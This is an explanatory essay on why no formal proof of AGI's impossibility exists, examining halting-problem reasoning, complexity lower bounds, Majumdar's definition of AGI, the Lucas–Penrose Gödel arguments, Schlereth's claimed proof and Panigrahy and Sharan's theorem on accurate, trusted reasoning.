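# Why there is no formal proof that artificial general intelligence is impossible, and what informal arguments about future technology can establish

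## What an impossibility proof is and what one about general intelligence would have to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do, about as well as people do. Scientists and philosophers have argued about whether anyone can build one for about as long as computers have existed, and Alan Turing answered a list of objections as early as 1950. Most of the arguments on both sides are informal. People who think AGI is feasible point to the human brain, the growth of computing power, or earlier technologies that experts had dismissed. Some of their opponents have claimed to prove mathematically that AGI cannot be built.

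No proof that artificial general intelligence is impossible has held up so far, and nobody has formally proved that it is possible either. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, expects that if a system with a human command of language ever appears, it will appear before anyone proves that such a system is possible. Judging claims of a proof requires knowing what the proof would have to contain, and the easiest place to start is with an impossibility that somebody did prove.

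### The parts of an impossibility proof

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an impossibility theorem as a demonstration that a particular problem cannot be solved as the claim states it. The standard example from computing is the halting problem, which goes back to Turing's work of 1936. The problem is to write a program that can inspect any other program and determine in advance whether it will finish or run forever. The proof that no such program exists takes four steps.

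1. Suppose that somebody has written it, and call it H. Given the text of any program P and any input, H always stops, and it prints "halts" if P stops on that input and "loops" if P runs for ever.
2. Use H to write a new program, D. D takes the text of a program P and asks H what P does when its input is its own text. If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "loops", D stops.
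3. Run D on its own text. If D stops, then H printed "loops", and H was wrong about D. If D runs for ever, then H printed "halts", and H was wrong again.
4. So H gives a wrong answer on at least one program, which contradicts step 1. Nobody can have written H.

This is a formal impossibility result because it meets four conditions. The objects are exactly defined as all programs in a language with unambiguous rules. The property is also exactly defined, since a program must stop on every input and print the right answer. The claim covers every program in the class, including those nobody has thought of. Finally, the conclusion follows by deduction alone and does not rely on experience, so faster chips and cleverer programmers make no difference to step 3.

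The result is also narrow, because it rules out only a general method for deciding whether programs stop. Anyone can see that a program which prints one word will stop. The result also concerns programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ᵐ different states, so if it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without stopping, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself for ever. A larger machine could in principle count the steps and so decide whether the smaller one will stop. Programmers are still right to take the halting problem seriously, because for an ordinary laptop 2ᵐ is too large for anyone ever to do the count, but that reason is a judgement about real machines and not part of the proof.

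### Linking premises and plausibility arguments

A judgement of that sort is a linking premise, meaning an unproved statement that the objects in a theorem correspond to real machines, minds or tasks. Even the word "computable" depends on one. Mathematicians call a function computable if some program can work it out, given unlimited time and memory. The Church–Turing thesis is that this definition covers every procedure that a person could carry out by following rules. It has no proof, because "a procedure that a person could carry out" is not a mathematical object. Mathematicians accept it largely because many attempts since the 1930s to define computation exactly have produced the same class of functions.

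That is an informal plausibility argument, which uses analogy, experience or known science to make a claim more or less likely without proving it. An argument that applies a theorem to machines therefore combines a proof with an informal argument, and it is only as strong as the informal part. Someone who accepts the theorem and gives the linking premise a 30 per cent chance of being true has reason to give the conclusion at least a 30 per cent chance, and the certainty of the mathematics does not raise that figure. If the premise turns out to be false, the theorem remains true but no longer supports the conclusion about machines.

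Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists more than forty limiting results that bear on AI, records whether each has a proof, and sorts them by mechanism. Limits of deduction come from the work of Gödel and Turing. Limits of induction arise because many hypotheses fit any finite set of observations, and limits of indistinguishability because different causes can produce the same observations. Trade-offs are sets of goals that nobody can meet together, and intractability covers problems that need more memory or computing power than is available. Brcic and Yampolskiy usually mark results about purely mathematical objects as proven without qualification, including Rice's theorem, which extends the halting problem to nearly every question about what a program does. They are more hesitant about results on future machines. They question the definition of "superhuman" in their entry for the theorem that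 people cannot predict a superhuman AI, and they count the uncontrollability of AI as proven only "under degenerate conditions".

None of their entries is a theorem that AGI cannot exist. This is partly to be expected, since they assume that intelligent behaviour which achieves its goals is computable.

### Four senses of "impossible"

People use "impossible" in at least four senses, and an argument for one of them often gets credit for another.

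A program that solves the halting problem is logically impossible because its description contradicts itself, so no engineer could build one.

A perpetual motion machine is impossible because it would violate the conservation of energy, a physical law that people learned from observation. The idea of a wheel that turns forever and drives a mill is logically consistent, so the machine's impossibility is exactly as certain as the law, which is very certain.

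Other problems are intractable. They can be solved, but solving them seems to need resources that grow faster than n², n³ or any other fixed power of the problem's size, n. For example, suppose a machine starts only when its 300 on-off switches meet a complicated set of logical conditions. Trying every setting to find out whether any of them starts it would take about 10⁹⁰ attempts. For most problems of this kind, nobody has proved that every method must need resources that grow this fast.

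Finally, a thing may be beyond present methods. Nobody can land people on Mars this year, but no physical law or theorem rules it out, and it may be possible in thirty years.

Something is possible in principle if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out. It is feasible in practice only if people could also achieve it with resources and knowledge they could obtain. A proof that AGI is impossible in principle would have to show that AGI conflicts with logic or physical law. A proof that AGI is intractable would be weaker, but it would be enough for most purposes.

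Such a proof could rest on one of three things: uncomputability, a lower bound on resources, or a law of physics. Guerzhoy sorts the arguments against language models (programs that produce text one piece at a time) into a slightly longer list, which also includes claims that such models cannot represent the required behaviour, that they cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data, and that language is not a computational process at all. A limit on what one design can represent does not rule out other designs. The claim about learning is also a lower bound on a resource, in this case data. Guerzhoy can classify the claim that language is not a computational process, but cannot put it in formal terms.

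### Uncomputability

The most sweeping result would be that AGI requires some function that no program can compute. This can't be shown for an AGI that only has to match what a person does in a lifetime. Uncomputable functions have infinitely many possible inputs, but a person receives only finitely many in a lifetime, and a program can contain a finite list of inputs and their outputs.

A typed conversation might use an alphabet of 30 symbols: the letters, a space, a full stop, a comma and a question mark. There are 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, different texts of 1,000 characters, and shorter texts add only about 3 per cent to that number. A hypothetical table could have one row for each text. Each row would contain everything a particular person and a visitor had typed so far, followed by the reply the person would give. A very simple program could find the right row and print the reply, and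 it would answer as the person would in any conversation up to that length. Since each row contains the whole conversation so far, the replies would also reflect whatever the person learns during it. If the person might answer in several ways, the row can give the probability of each reply.

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this kind in 1981 for a different purpose, to show that a thing could behave intelligently and still have no intelligence, because all it does is look up answers. The table is finite, so the function it records is computable, however deep the thoughts behind the replies may have been. Even the halting problem becomes computable if we limit the length of the programs and their inputs, because one of the possible tables of answers is the right one, though nobody has a method for filling it in.

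The same reasoning extends from typing to everything a person does, because a life is finite. It requires a modest and reasonable assumption about bodies, that differences in sensory input far below the noise in the nerves do not affect what anyone does. Without this assumption, the list of inputs could be infinite, since the eyes and ears take in quantities that vary continuously. An argument from Gödel's theorem that minds surpass machines has to rest on something outside every such finite record.

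Block's machine is logically possible, but it can't be built. The table for a conversation shorter than this page has 10¹⁴⁷⁷ rows, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Whether some much smaller program has the same behaviour is a question about resources.

### Lower bounds on resources

A lower bound is a proof that every method of solving a problem needs at least a certain amount of time, memory or machinery. Researchers often measure machinery in Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn two bits into one. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) points out that any program that runs in polynomial time can be converted into a circuit of polynomial size with little overhead, which makes circuits a fair measure.

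A simple counting argument proves that hard functions exist. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions from n bits to a single bit. A gate can perform any of 16 operations and takes its two inputs from the n bits or from other gates, so s gates allow at most (16(n + s)²)ˢ different circuits. The number of circuits reaches the number of functions only when s is of the order of 2ⁿ/n, so almost every function needs about that many gates. For 1,000 input bits, that is about 10²⁹⁸ gates.

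Golovnev and Gurumukhani (2026), in *Sumset Structure in Local Computation*, call it notoriously hard to find a specific function, computable in polynomial time, for which anyone can prove more than a trivial bound. A circuit that depends on all n inputs needs n − 1 gates just to connect them. Researchers usually prove higher bounds by gate elimination. They set one input to a fixed value, show that at least k gates become unnecessary, and repeat with the next input, for a total of about kn. They had reached 2.5n by 1977, 3n by 1984 and 3.1n in 2022. For circuits with every kind of two-input gate, the highest figure that Yianni and Allahyar (2026) cite in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* is 4n less a small correction, or about 4,000 gates for 1,000 input bits. It comes from a report that Mishra and Santhanam revised on 3 November 2026, though Chukhin and colleagues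 still give 3.5n for the same two researchers.

The most famous open question in this area is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The puzzle of the 300 switches is an instance of satisfiability, or SAT, which belongs to NP. Checking one setting of the switches is quick, but nobody knows whether finding one that works can be quick as well. Most researchers suspect that it cannot. Showing that circuits for SAT must grow faster than any polynomial would be enough to prove this. Yianni and Allahyar's lower bound, for one version of SAT and one way of writing it in bits, is only about 2.4 times the length of the input. "There's no road map," Michael Sipser, who spent years on the problem in the 1980s, said of the search for a proof in Quanta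 Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023).

Lower bounds are hard to prove because they have to hold against every algorithm, including those that nobody has imagined. Some of these seem to have been found in 2026. Complexity theorists had long used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve SAT with three terms per clause must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. Chukhin and colleagues credit OpenAI with an algorithm that refutes it, with an exponent of the order of n/√(log n) where the conjecture required a multiple of n. This is still far slower than polynomial time, so P may well differ from NP. But if the algorithm is correct, arguments can no longer use the hypothesis as a premise. Proof methods are also limited. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that a broad family of techniques,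 including those behind most circuit bounds of the time, cannot yield the bounds that P versus NP requires unless certain widely trusted cryptographic assumptions are false.

On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP differs from VNP, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Leslie Valiant conjectured this in 1979. It is the counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations by addition and multiplication. Earlier that month, Chukhin and colleagues had described a closely related statement as far beyond current techniques. Software has checked the logical steps, but no human mathematician had checked Anthropic's proof when it came out, according to company documentation reported in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The result does not settle P versus NP, but Root.cz reports that the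 complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far away.

A proof that P ≠ NP would still be a long way from a theorem about AGI. P ≠ NP is a worst-case result, about the hardest instances of problems whose size has no upper limit. People do not solve the hardest instances of SAT with a million variables, and a machine that matches people need not solve them either. To apply the theorem to AGI, someone would have to name a task that people perform, show that it gets harder without limit as it grows, and show that people succeed on the hard cases. Guerzhoy argues that even the sceptical arguments he can formalise are far from proof, partly because of this gap between worst and typical cases and partly because cognitive science is undeveloped. The Ingenia theorem of 2024, about learning human-like behaviour from data, is an attempt to close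 the gap between worst and typical cases.

### A law of physics

The remaining approach is to derive from a law of nature that no machine subject to it can do what people do. Physics does limit computation. Signals travel no faster than light, and a computer that erases a bit at room temperature must give off at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. These limits constrain a machine's speed and energy use. To show that they make the job impossible, a proof would also need a lower bound on the number of steps the job requires, and such bounds are very hard to prove.

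Brcic and Yampolskiy also list some physical limits on inference, from work by David Wolpert and others, and conclude that nothing inside the universe can model the whole of it completely. This limit applies to people as much as to computers. A law that ruled out AGI would have to apply to everything engineers could build but not to the brain, and no known law does.

### The missing definition

Any impossibility proof needs a mathematical definition of AGI. Uncomputability is a property of functions, so a proof of uncomputability has to specify a function. A lower bound needs a family of problems of increasing size, and a physical prohibition needs a stated level of performance that physical law rules out. An informal definition such as "performs about as well as people do" supplies none of these. People differ from one another, as *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar 2026) points out, and there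 is no standard list of tasks on which to compare them.

Majumdar instead defines AGI exactly, as a relation between an agent and four other things: a family of tasks, a distribution that weights the tasks, a scoring rule, and a budget of computing power, memory, time, data and tools. The agent must satisfy nine conditions. The basic one is breadth. On a task picked at random according to the weights, the agent must reach the pass mark θ with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted failure rate. Other conditions require, for example, that practice on earlier tasks helps with new ones, that the agent copes with small changes to a task, and that its confidence in its answers is realistic.

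Majumdar then proves that the same agent can have AGI under one set of weights and lack it under another. The proof uses an extreme case, putting all the weight first on a task the agent does well and then on one it does badly, but less extreme weights can also change the result. For example, if an agent passes every written task but fails every task of finding its way around an unfamiliar town, and δ is 10 per cent, it meets the breadth condition when finding its way carries 5 per cent of the weight but not when it carries 20 per cent.

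Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small shifts in the weights can destroy AGI, but the proof requires a shift larger than δ. If δ is 10 per cent, more than a tenth of the weight has to move onto tasks that the agent fails. A small shift could stop an agent from counting as AGI if it was already close to the limit, but not if it had a comfortable margin.

A definition that avoids choosing weights by demanding success under all of them would exclude people. Majumdar shows that, for a finite list of tasks, the agent's guaranteed average is then its score on its worst task, and people routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic. "A machine that can solve any problem" is no better as a definition. No program qualifies if the problems include the halting problem, and if someone shortens the list until success is within reach, the definition depends entirely on which problems remain.

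Majumdar concludes that a claim about AGI is undefined unless it specifies tasks, weights, scoring and budget, and that forecasts of a date for AGI are category errors. The theorems do not fully support this. Whether someone is fluent in French also depends on what the examiner asks and how the marks are weighted, but the word is still useful because sensible tests mostly agree. Similarly, if a machine passed under every weighting that informed people seriously proposed, there would be little left to dispute. A proof of impossibility, however, does have to specify the tasks and weights, and its result may not hold for others.

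Majumdar's most dramatic result is that no program can reliably certify, from an agent's description, that the agent has AGI. This doesn't show that AGI is impossible, because the proof assumes that at least one agent has it. The proof is also open to some doubt, because it relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs without a time limit, whereas these agents have one. For a finite list of tasks, an examiner could in principle run the agent on each task until time ran out and count the passes.

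### Questions for each case

Four questions apply to any argument that claims to limit what machines can do. What exactly does it prove? Which class of objects does the proof cover? Which premise extends the result from that class to real machines, minds or tasks? Would the same argument also rule out something that exists?

Often the quickest way to check an impossibility argument is to ask what else it would rule out, because this works even when the mathematics is hard to follow. Human beings are physical systems that do human cognitive tasks, so an argument that would rule them out too contains a mistake, even if no one can find it. Working programs provide the same kind of check. An argument which implies that no machine can translate a newspaper article must be wrong, because programs already do this.

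Guerzhoy applies a version of this check to intractability. Suppose that producing creatures with human language is an intractable problem if P ≠ NP. Physical processes on Earth did produce such creatures, so he argues that either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. There is a third possibility. Intractability describes how effort grows over a whole class of ever larger instances, and evolution had to solve only one of them, over billions of years. That instance may have been manageable even if the class is hard. A sceptic who gives this reply weakens their own case against artificial general intelligence, because engineers also need to solve only one instance, and a theorem about the whole class does not show that theirs is hard.

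## The argument from Gödel's theorem that no machine can match the mind

The best-known attempt to derive a limit on machine minds from a theorem uses the two incompleteness theorems that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose both argued from them that people can do something no computer can. Gödel drew a weaker conclusion, and later logicians worked out how far his theorems support the stronger one.

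### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a list of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them, stated exactly enough that a computer can check each step. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, which covers addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless, because in ordinary logic any statement can be derived from a contradiction. A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. Some systems are complete, including one for Euclid's geometry (Koellner 2018, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*).

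By Gödel's first theorem, no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic is complete. The main steps for any such system F are as follows.

1. Give every formula and every proof in F a number. Statements about proofs then become statements about whole numbers, which F can express.
2. Use the numbering to construct a sentence, G(F), which is true exactly when F contains no proof of G(F).
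3. Suppose F proves G(F). Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so F can also prove that this proof exists. That contradicts G(F), so F is inconsistent.
4. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is true.

Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency to show that F also cannot prove the negation of G(F). J. Barkley Rosser later removed the need for that assumption by using a different sentence.

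G(F) has ordinary mathematical content, although it looks like a play on words. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments* (2020) describes it as a natural way of writing "F is consistent" in the language of arithmetic. It is equivalent to the statement that a certain program searching for a contradiction in F runs for ever.

Gödel's second theorem comes from carrying out these steps inside F. F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which step 4 rules out. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

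### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that the first theorem refutes mechanism, the view that the mind works like a machine. His argument has four steps.

1. A machine that states truths of arithmetic has a finite set of starting assumptions and rules, so its output corresponds to the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, the machine can never produce G(F) as true.
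3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot. This holds for every machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Turing had answered an argument of this type in 1950. He wrote that people make mistakes too, and that catching out one machine is a petty triumph because another machine could answer the question. Lucas replied that he wanted to show only that minds and machines differ, not that minds are better. He argued that anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must say which machine, and that machine will have a Gödel sentence. If an engineer adds the sentence as an axiom, or adds a routine that produces such sentences without end, the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence.

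The problem is in step 3, because the theorem shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional statement itself. Hilary Putnam raised this objection when Lucas first presented the argument to him. To outdo the machine, a person must also know that F is consistent, which can be very hard to establish even for a simple system.

Suppose we add Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, to Peano arithmetic as an extra axiom. If the conjecture is false, a finite calculation can confirm a counterexample, so the new system is inconsistent. If it is true, the new system contains only truths and is consistent. Anyone who could see that this system's Gödel sentence is true would therefore have proved Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to do since 1742. A formal system that reproduced everything a human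 mathematician can prove would presumably be far more complicated than this one.

Lucas had two replies. The first, in 1961, was that we may reasonably take ourselves to be consistent. People contradict themselves, but they treat a contradiction as a mistake and withdraw one side of it, while an inconsistent machine would assert anything. This isn't quite right, because a machine might contain a contradiction so deep that it would not surface for centuries, and until then the machine would seem as discriminating as a person. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, the text of a 1990 lecture, concedes that the Gödelian argument "can avail us nothing" against this possibility. He rejects the possibility on other grounds, chiefly that it would undermine all rational argument, including the arguments for mechanism.

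His second reply, in the same lecture, puts the burden of proof on the person who proposes a machine as a model of the mind. That person must say whether the machine would ever assert its own Gödel sentence, G(F). If it would, it is inconsistent and is no model of a mind. If it would not, there is a sentence it cannot prove, so it must be consistent, and the human listener now knows that G(F) is true.

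But the listener has received information that the machine did not have. Given the same information, the machine could also derive G(F), because it can already prove that G(F) follows from its consistency. Lucas would say that the better-informed machine is a different machine, but by that standard a person who learns something becomes a different mind.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that people may be machines but unable to find out which ones. Lucas called this vacuous because it doesn't specify any machine. But a neuroscientist can have good evidence that brains work mechanically without knowing all the rules they follow. In his rejoinder, *Satan stultified*, Lucas (2003) accepted another of Benacerraf's points, that the argument cannot be purely mathematical and needs philosophical premises. By his own account, then, Lucas has not given a formal proof that minds are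 not machines.

C. H. Whiteley made a simpler objection in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can say that it is true without contradicting themselves. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas's mind is inferior to everyone else's, or of a different kind. Any reasoner, human or not, will face some sentences about itself that only others can consistently assert.

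Step 1 has another weakness, which is that it leaves out machines that can withdraw their assertions. Lucas did consider a machine that adopts unproved statements and drops them if they cause trouble. He replied that it must work either at random or by rules, and that Gödel's method applies if it works by rules. A counterexample is a machine that follows simple rules and begins by asserting, of every program, that it will run for ever. The machine then runs all the programs, a few steps of each in turn, and whenever one stops, it withdraws its assertion about that program. It eventually withdraws every false assertion and never withdraws a true one. Since every Gödel sentence is equivalent to a statement that some program runs for ever, the machine ends up asserting every true Gödel sentence.

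No formal system has exactly these settled opinions as its theorems. Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold both studied procedures of this type in 1965. The drawback is that the machine can never determine with certainty which of its current assertions will survive. Mathematicians are in a similar position, since they occasionally have to retract published theorems.

### Penrose's two versions

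Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and tried to address the possibility that we do not know which machine we are.

1. Mathematicians can convince one another by argument, so if they judge truth by following a procedure, it is essentially the same procedure, F, for all of them.
2. If they could know F and see that it was reliable, they could also see that G(F) was true, although F does not yield it. So F would have to be too obscure for them to recognise as the one they follow.
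3. But mathematicians do not accept results on the authority of obscure rules. They break a proof into steps that are each simple and obvious.
4. So there is no such procedure.

The third premise is about the proofs that mathematicians write down, while F is supposed to describe whatever happens in their heads when a step strikes them as obvious. The proofs can be simple even if that mental process is extremely complicated. For example, most people can tell at once whether a sentence in their own language is grammatical, but linguists still can't write out all the rules people use to do this.

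Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a different argument. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) called it more novel and interesting than the familiar one and said that other readers had widely ignored it. In the version below, which closely follows Penrose's (1996) restatement, "I am F" means that F captures every method of mathematical proof open to humans.

1. Suppose that I am F.
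2. Methods of mathematical proof lead only to truths, so F is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On my supposition that axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. So G(F′) is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. But I have just worked out G(F′) from the supposition that I am F, and F′ should contain everything I can work out from that supposition.
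6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other system.

This argument has an advantage over Lucas's because nobody has to discover which system describes them. A person only has to suppose that a particular system does and see what follows.

Chalmers objected to step 2 on the grounds that any reasoner certain of its own soundness falls into contradiction, whether or not it is a computer. Daryl McCullough, who also commented on the book, reached a similar view. *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma, 2006) quotes his conclusion, in which he accepts that we cannot formalise our own reasoning and be certain that the result is sound. He takes this as a limit on how well we can reason about our own reasoning, not as a shortcoming of computers relative to people.

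Penrose replied that self-trust is harmless as long as it covers only one type of statement, that a given program never stops. He described an imaginary reasoner that asserts all the true statements of this type and no false ones, and that can believe without contradiction that it is always right. This is correct, but step 3 depends on trusting what F can derive from "I am F", which is not a statement of this type.

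Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, formalized the problem with Penrose's argument. The argument needs type-free notions of truth and provability, which apply even to sentences containing those same notions. Such notions easily produce paradoxes like "this sentence is not true". Koellner set out a natural system of rules for them, called DTK, and showed that Penrose's argument fails in it.

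The logician Solomon Feferman found technical mistakes in *Shadows of the Mind*. The most serious concerned which statement Gödel's original sentence is equivalent to. Penrose conceded the mistakes and corrected them in later printings, but said they did not affect his main argument.

If thought cannot be computation, something in the brain must do what no computer can. Penrose proposed that the brain uses an undiscovered physical law governing how quantum states collapse. The law would be non-computable, meaning that no program could predict its effects. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this process happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* rightly treats this idea as completely separate from the argument based on Gödel, since either could be wrong without the other. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allows thought to be computation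 in some sense, though not of a type that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could carry out. So even if Penrose is right, engineers could still try to build a device that uses the same physics.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel claimed that either the human mind surpasses every machine in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve by any means, or both. Logicians call such problems absolutely undecidable. Gödel described this claim, now known as Gödel's disjunction, as a "mathematically established fact". He did not claim that his theorems show the mind to be more than a machine.

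Suppose that an idealised mathematician has unlimited time and memory and never makes a mistake, and that some machine produces exactly the statements she can prove. The corresponding system F is then sound, and therefore consistent, so G(F) is true but F does not prove it. She can't prove it either, and she can't disprove it, because it is true. G(F) is therefore a problem that she can never solve.

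Gödel believed the first alternative was true but did not think he could prove it. He thought a proof would become possible once someone resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

To find out how much anyone could prove, logicians had to write down rules for "the idealised mathematician can prove", just as Peano's axioms give rules for numbers. William Reinhardt did much of this work in the 1980s. Koellner uses a system called EAT, which adds such rules and a notion of truth to ordinary arithmetic. Under its rules, the mathematician accepts the axioms of arithmetic and whatever follows logically from what she can prove. Everything she can prove is true, and she can prove that she can prove it. She can also prove these rules.

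Putnam objected to Lucas that people do not know they are consistent. The last rule removes this objection, because in EAT the mathematician knows that whatever she proves is true. Even with this rule, Lucas's conclusion does not follow. The table gives the status of the main claims, assuming that EAT is consistent.

| Claim about the idealised mathematician | Status in EAT |
|---|---|
| Either no machine matches her output, or some problems are absolutely undecidable | Provable |
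| There is a particular machine that she can prove matches her output | Refutable |
| Some machine matches her output | Neither provable nor refutable |
| She can prove that some machine matches her output, without knowing which | Neither provable nor refutable |
| Some problems are absolutely undecidable | Neither provable nor refutable |

Reinhardt refuted the second claim with what is in effect Lucas's argument plus its missing premise. If a mathematician could prove that a particular machine matched her output, she could also prove that the machine's system was consistent, because she knows that her output is true. She could then prove the system's Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce, so their outputs would not match after all.

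To show that a system cannot prove a claim, logicians look for an interpretation in which all the system's rules hold but the claim is false. For the last three rows, we can interpret "she can prove it" as "it is true". Then all the rules hold, no problem is beyond her, and no machine matches her, because no machine lists exactly the truths of arithmetic. So EAT cannot prove any of the three claims.

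An interpretation in which she is a machine is much harder to construct. Reinhardt found one in which her output matches a machine's, and in 2000 Timothy Carlson found one in which she also knows that she is a machine but not which one. So EAT cannot refute any of the three claims either. DTK, the system that Koellner built for Penrose's second argument, again proves the disjunction but can neither prove nor refute either half.

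These results are the closest thing in the subject to a proof that no impossibility proof is available, but they apply only to proofs from particular axioms. Koellner thinks the axioms of EAT seem to include everything that defenders of the first alternative have assumed. If they do, those assumptions alone can never prove that the mind surpasses every machine. A convincing new principle about the mind, or physical evidence, might still settle the matter. The results show only that these assumptions cannot rule out that people are machines, not that people are machines.

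### The idealised mathematician and the useful machine

Koellner sets aside actual human minds, with their limitations and defects, along with creativity, moral judgement and everything else outside mathematics, as does *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019). The restriction is unavoidable because a real person's output is finite, and the lookup-table argument shows that for any finite record, some program could reproduce it. In 1983 the philosopher David Boyer made this point using Lucas himself and Fred Astaire as examples, arguing that after their deaths a machine could represent everything either man had done. Lucas answered that his argument concerned what a living person could still do. No test of an actual person or machine could confirm that claim, because it is about unlimited potential.

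Suppose that Lucas was right anyway. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that his success would refute strong artificial intelligence, the view that a machine could in principle have all the cognitive abilities of people. But the only thing the machine would certainly be unable to do is assert its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas admitted that this question was niggling, even trivial. He accepted that engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour, and that machines would do some of these things better than people. An employer who wanted a machine to run a laboratory or draft contracts would never notice that it couldn't assert its Gödel sentence. Nor does this inability prevent a machine from doing original mathematics, as the proofs that VP differs from VNP suggest, if they are correct.

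Lucas even said that if someone assembled enough valves and relays for the result to become unpredictable and answer Gödel's question correctly, the builder would have created a mind by a new method, and it would no longer be a machine in his sense. His conclusion is therefore about what to call such a device and how to explain its workings. The device could still qualify as AGI, which is usually defined by what a system can do.

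### Schlereth's "infinite choice barrier"

In 2025 Max Schlereth announced a proof that no algorithm can achieve AGI, however much computing power it has. His central claim, which he calls the infinite choice barrier, is about a program that must choose an answer to each problem in an infinite collection. He claims that for any margin of error, the program's answer to some problem will miss the best one by at least that margin. He assumes that no program can list the whole collection and that the measure of error is not trivial.

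Schlereth's proof rests on Rice's theorem. Being close to optimal on every problem is a property of what a program does, and some programs have it while others lack it. So, by Rice's theorem, no program can decide which programs have it. Schlereth concludes that no program has it.

Even if no program can decide which programs have a property, some program may still have it. It is easy to write a program that prints "yes" whatever the input, although no program can decide, for all programs, which of them do this. Schlereth's proof also assumes that the thing it is meant to rule out exists, because Rice's theorem applies only to properties that at least one program has.

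Schlereth's claim is also false as stated. Suppose the best answer to every problem in the collection is "no". A program that always prints "no" then makes no errors, even if the collection is infinite and impossible to list. A correct version of the claim would have to specify a task whose best answers are uncomputable and show that people get those answers right, since AGI only has to match people. Schlereth does not show this. He says that people act even where computation gives no answer, and that they may still be wrong, but a machine can also guess and be wrong.

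He supports the central claim with three further arguments. One is that a program with a fixed set of symbols can't form a concept that needs a new symbol, so a program that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at relativity. But new concepts do not need new symbols. Einstein published special relativity in German, with the ordinary alphabet and familiar mathematical notation, so the same argument would also imply that he could not have arrived at it.

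A second argument is that a program cannot leave the framework of rules it starts with. Yet a program with simple, fixed rules can write and run other programs that follow quite different rules. Whether a given program will find a good new framework is a fair question, but we can't answer it just by noting that the program starts with a framework.

The third argument is statistical. In some areas of life, extreme events are so common that the average has no finite value, and Schlereth concludes that prediction and learning are impossible there. Methods that depend on averages do fail in these areas, but others still work. The median, for example, can be well defined and easy to estimate. Schlereth also says that entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is undefined in these cases, but it is finite for the standard examples, the Pareto and Cauchy distributions. People who deal with these areas also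 face the same statistics.

### Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem

The proof in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) is valid. The first version of the paper set out to show that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI. The version for the 2026 FORC conference, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", terms that fit the mathematics better.

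Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning at the same time. Their theorem is about systems that may answer a question or reply "don't know". A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, and a group of people trust it if they assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

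The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. Let A be a system that examines a program and outputs whether it always stops. In the simplest case, A itself always stops and makes no random choices. We can write a program D that runs A on D's own code. If A outputs that D always stops, D goes into an endless loop. If A outputs anything else, D stops.

1. If A said that D always stops, D would loop and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never says this.
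2. So D stops.
3. People who trust A can follow steps 1 and 2, and so they can prove that D stops.
4. A can never give that answer, so there is a problem that these people can solve and A cannot.

A more elaborate version of D covers systems that make random choices.

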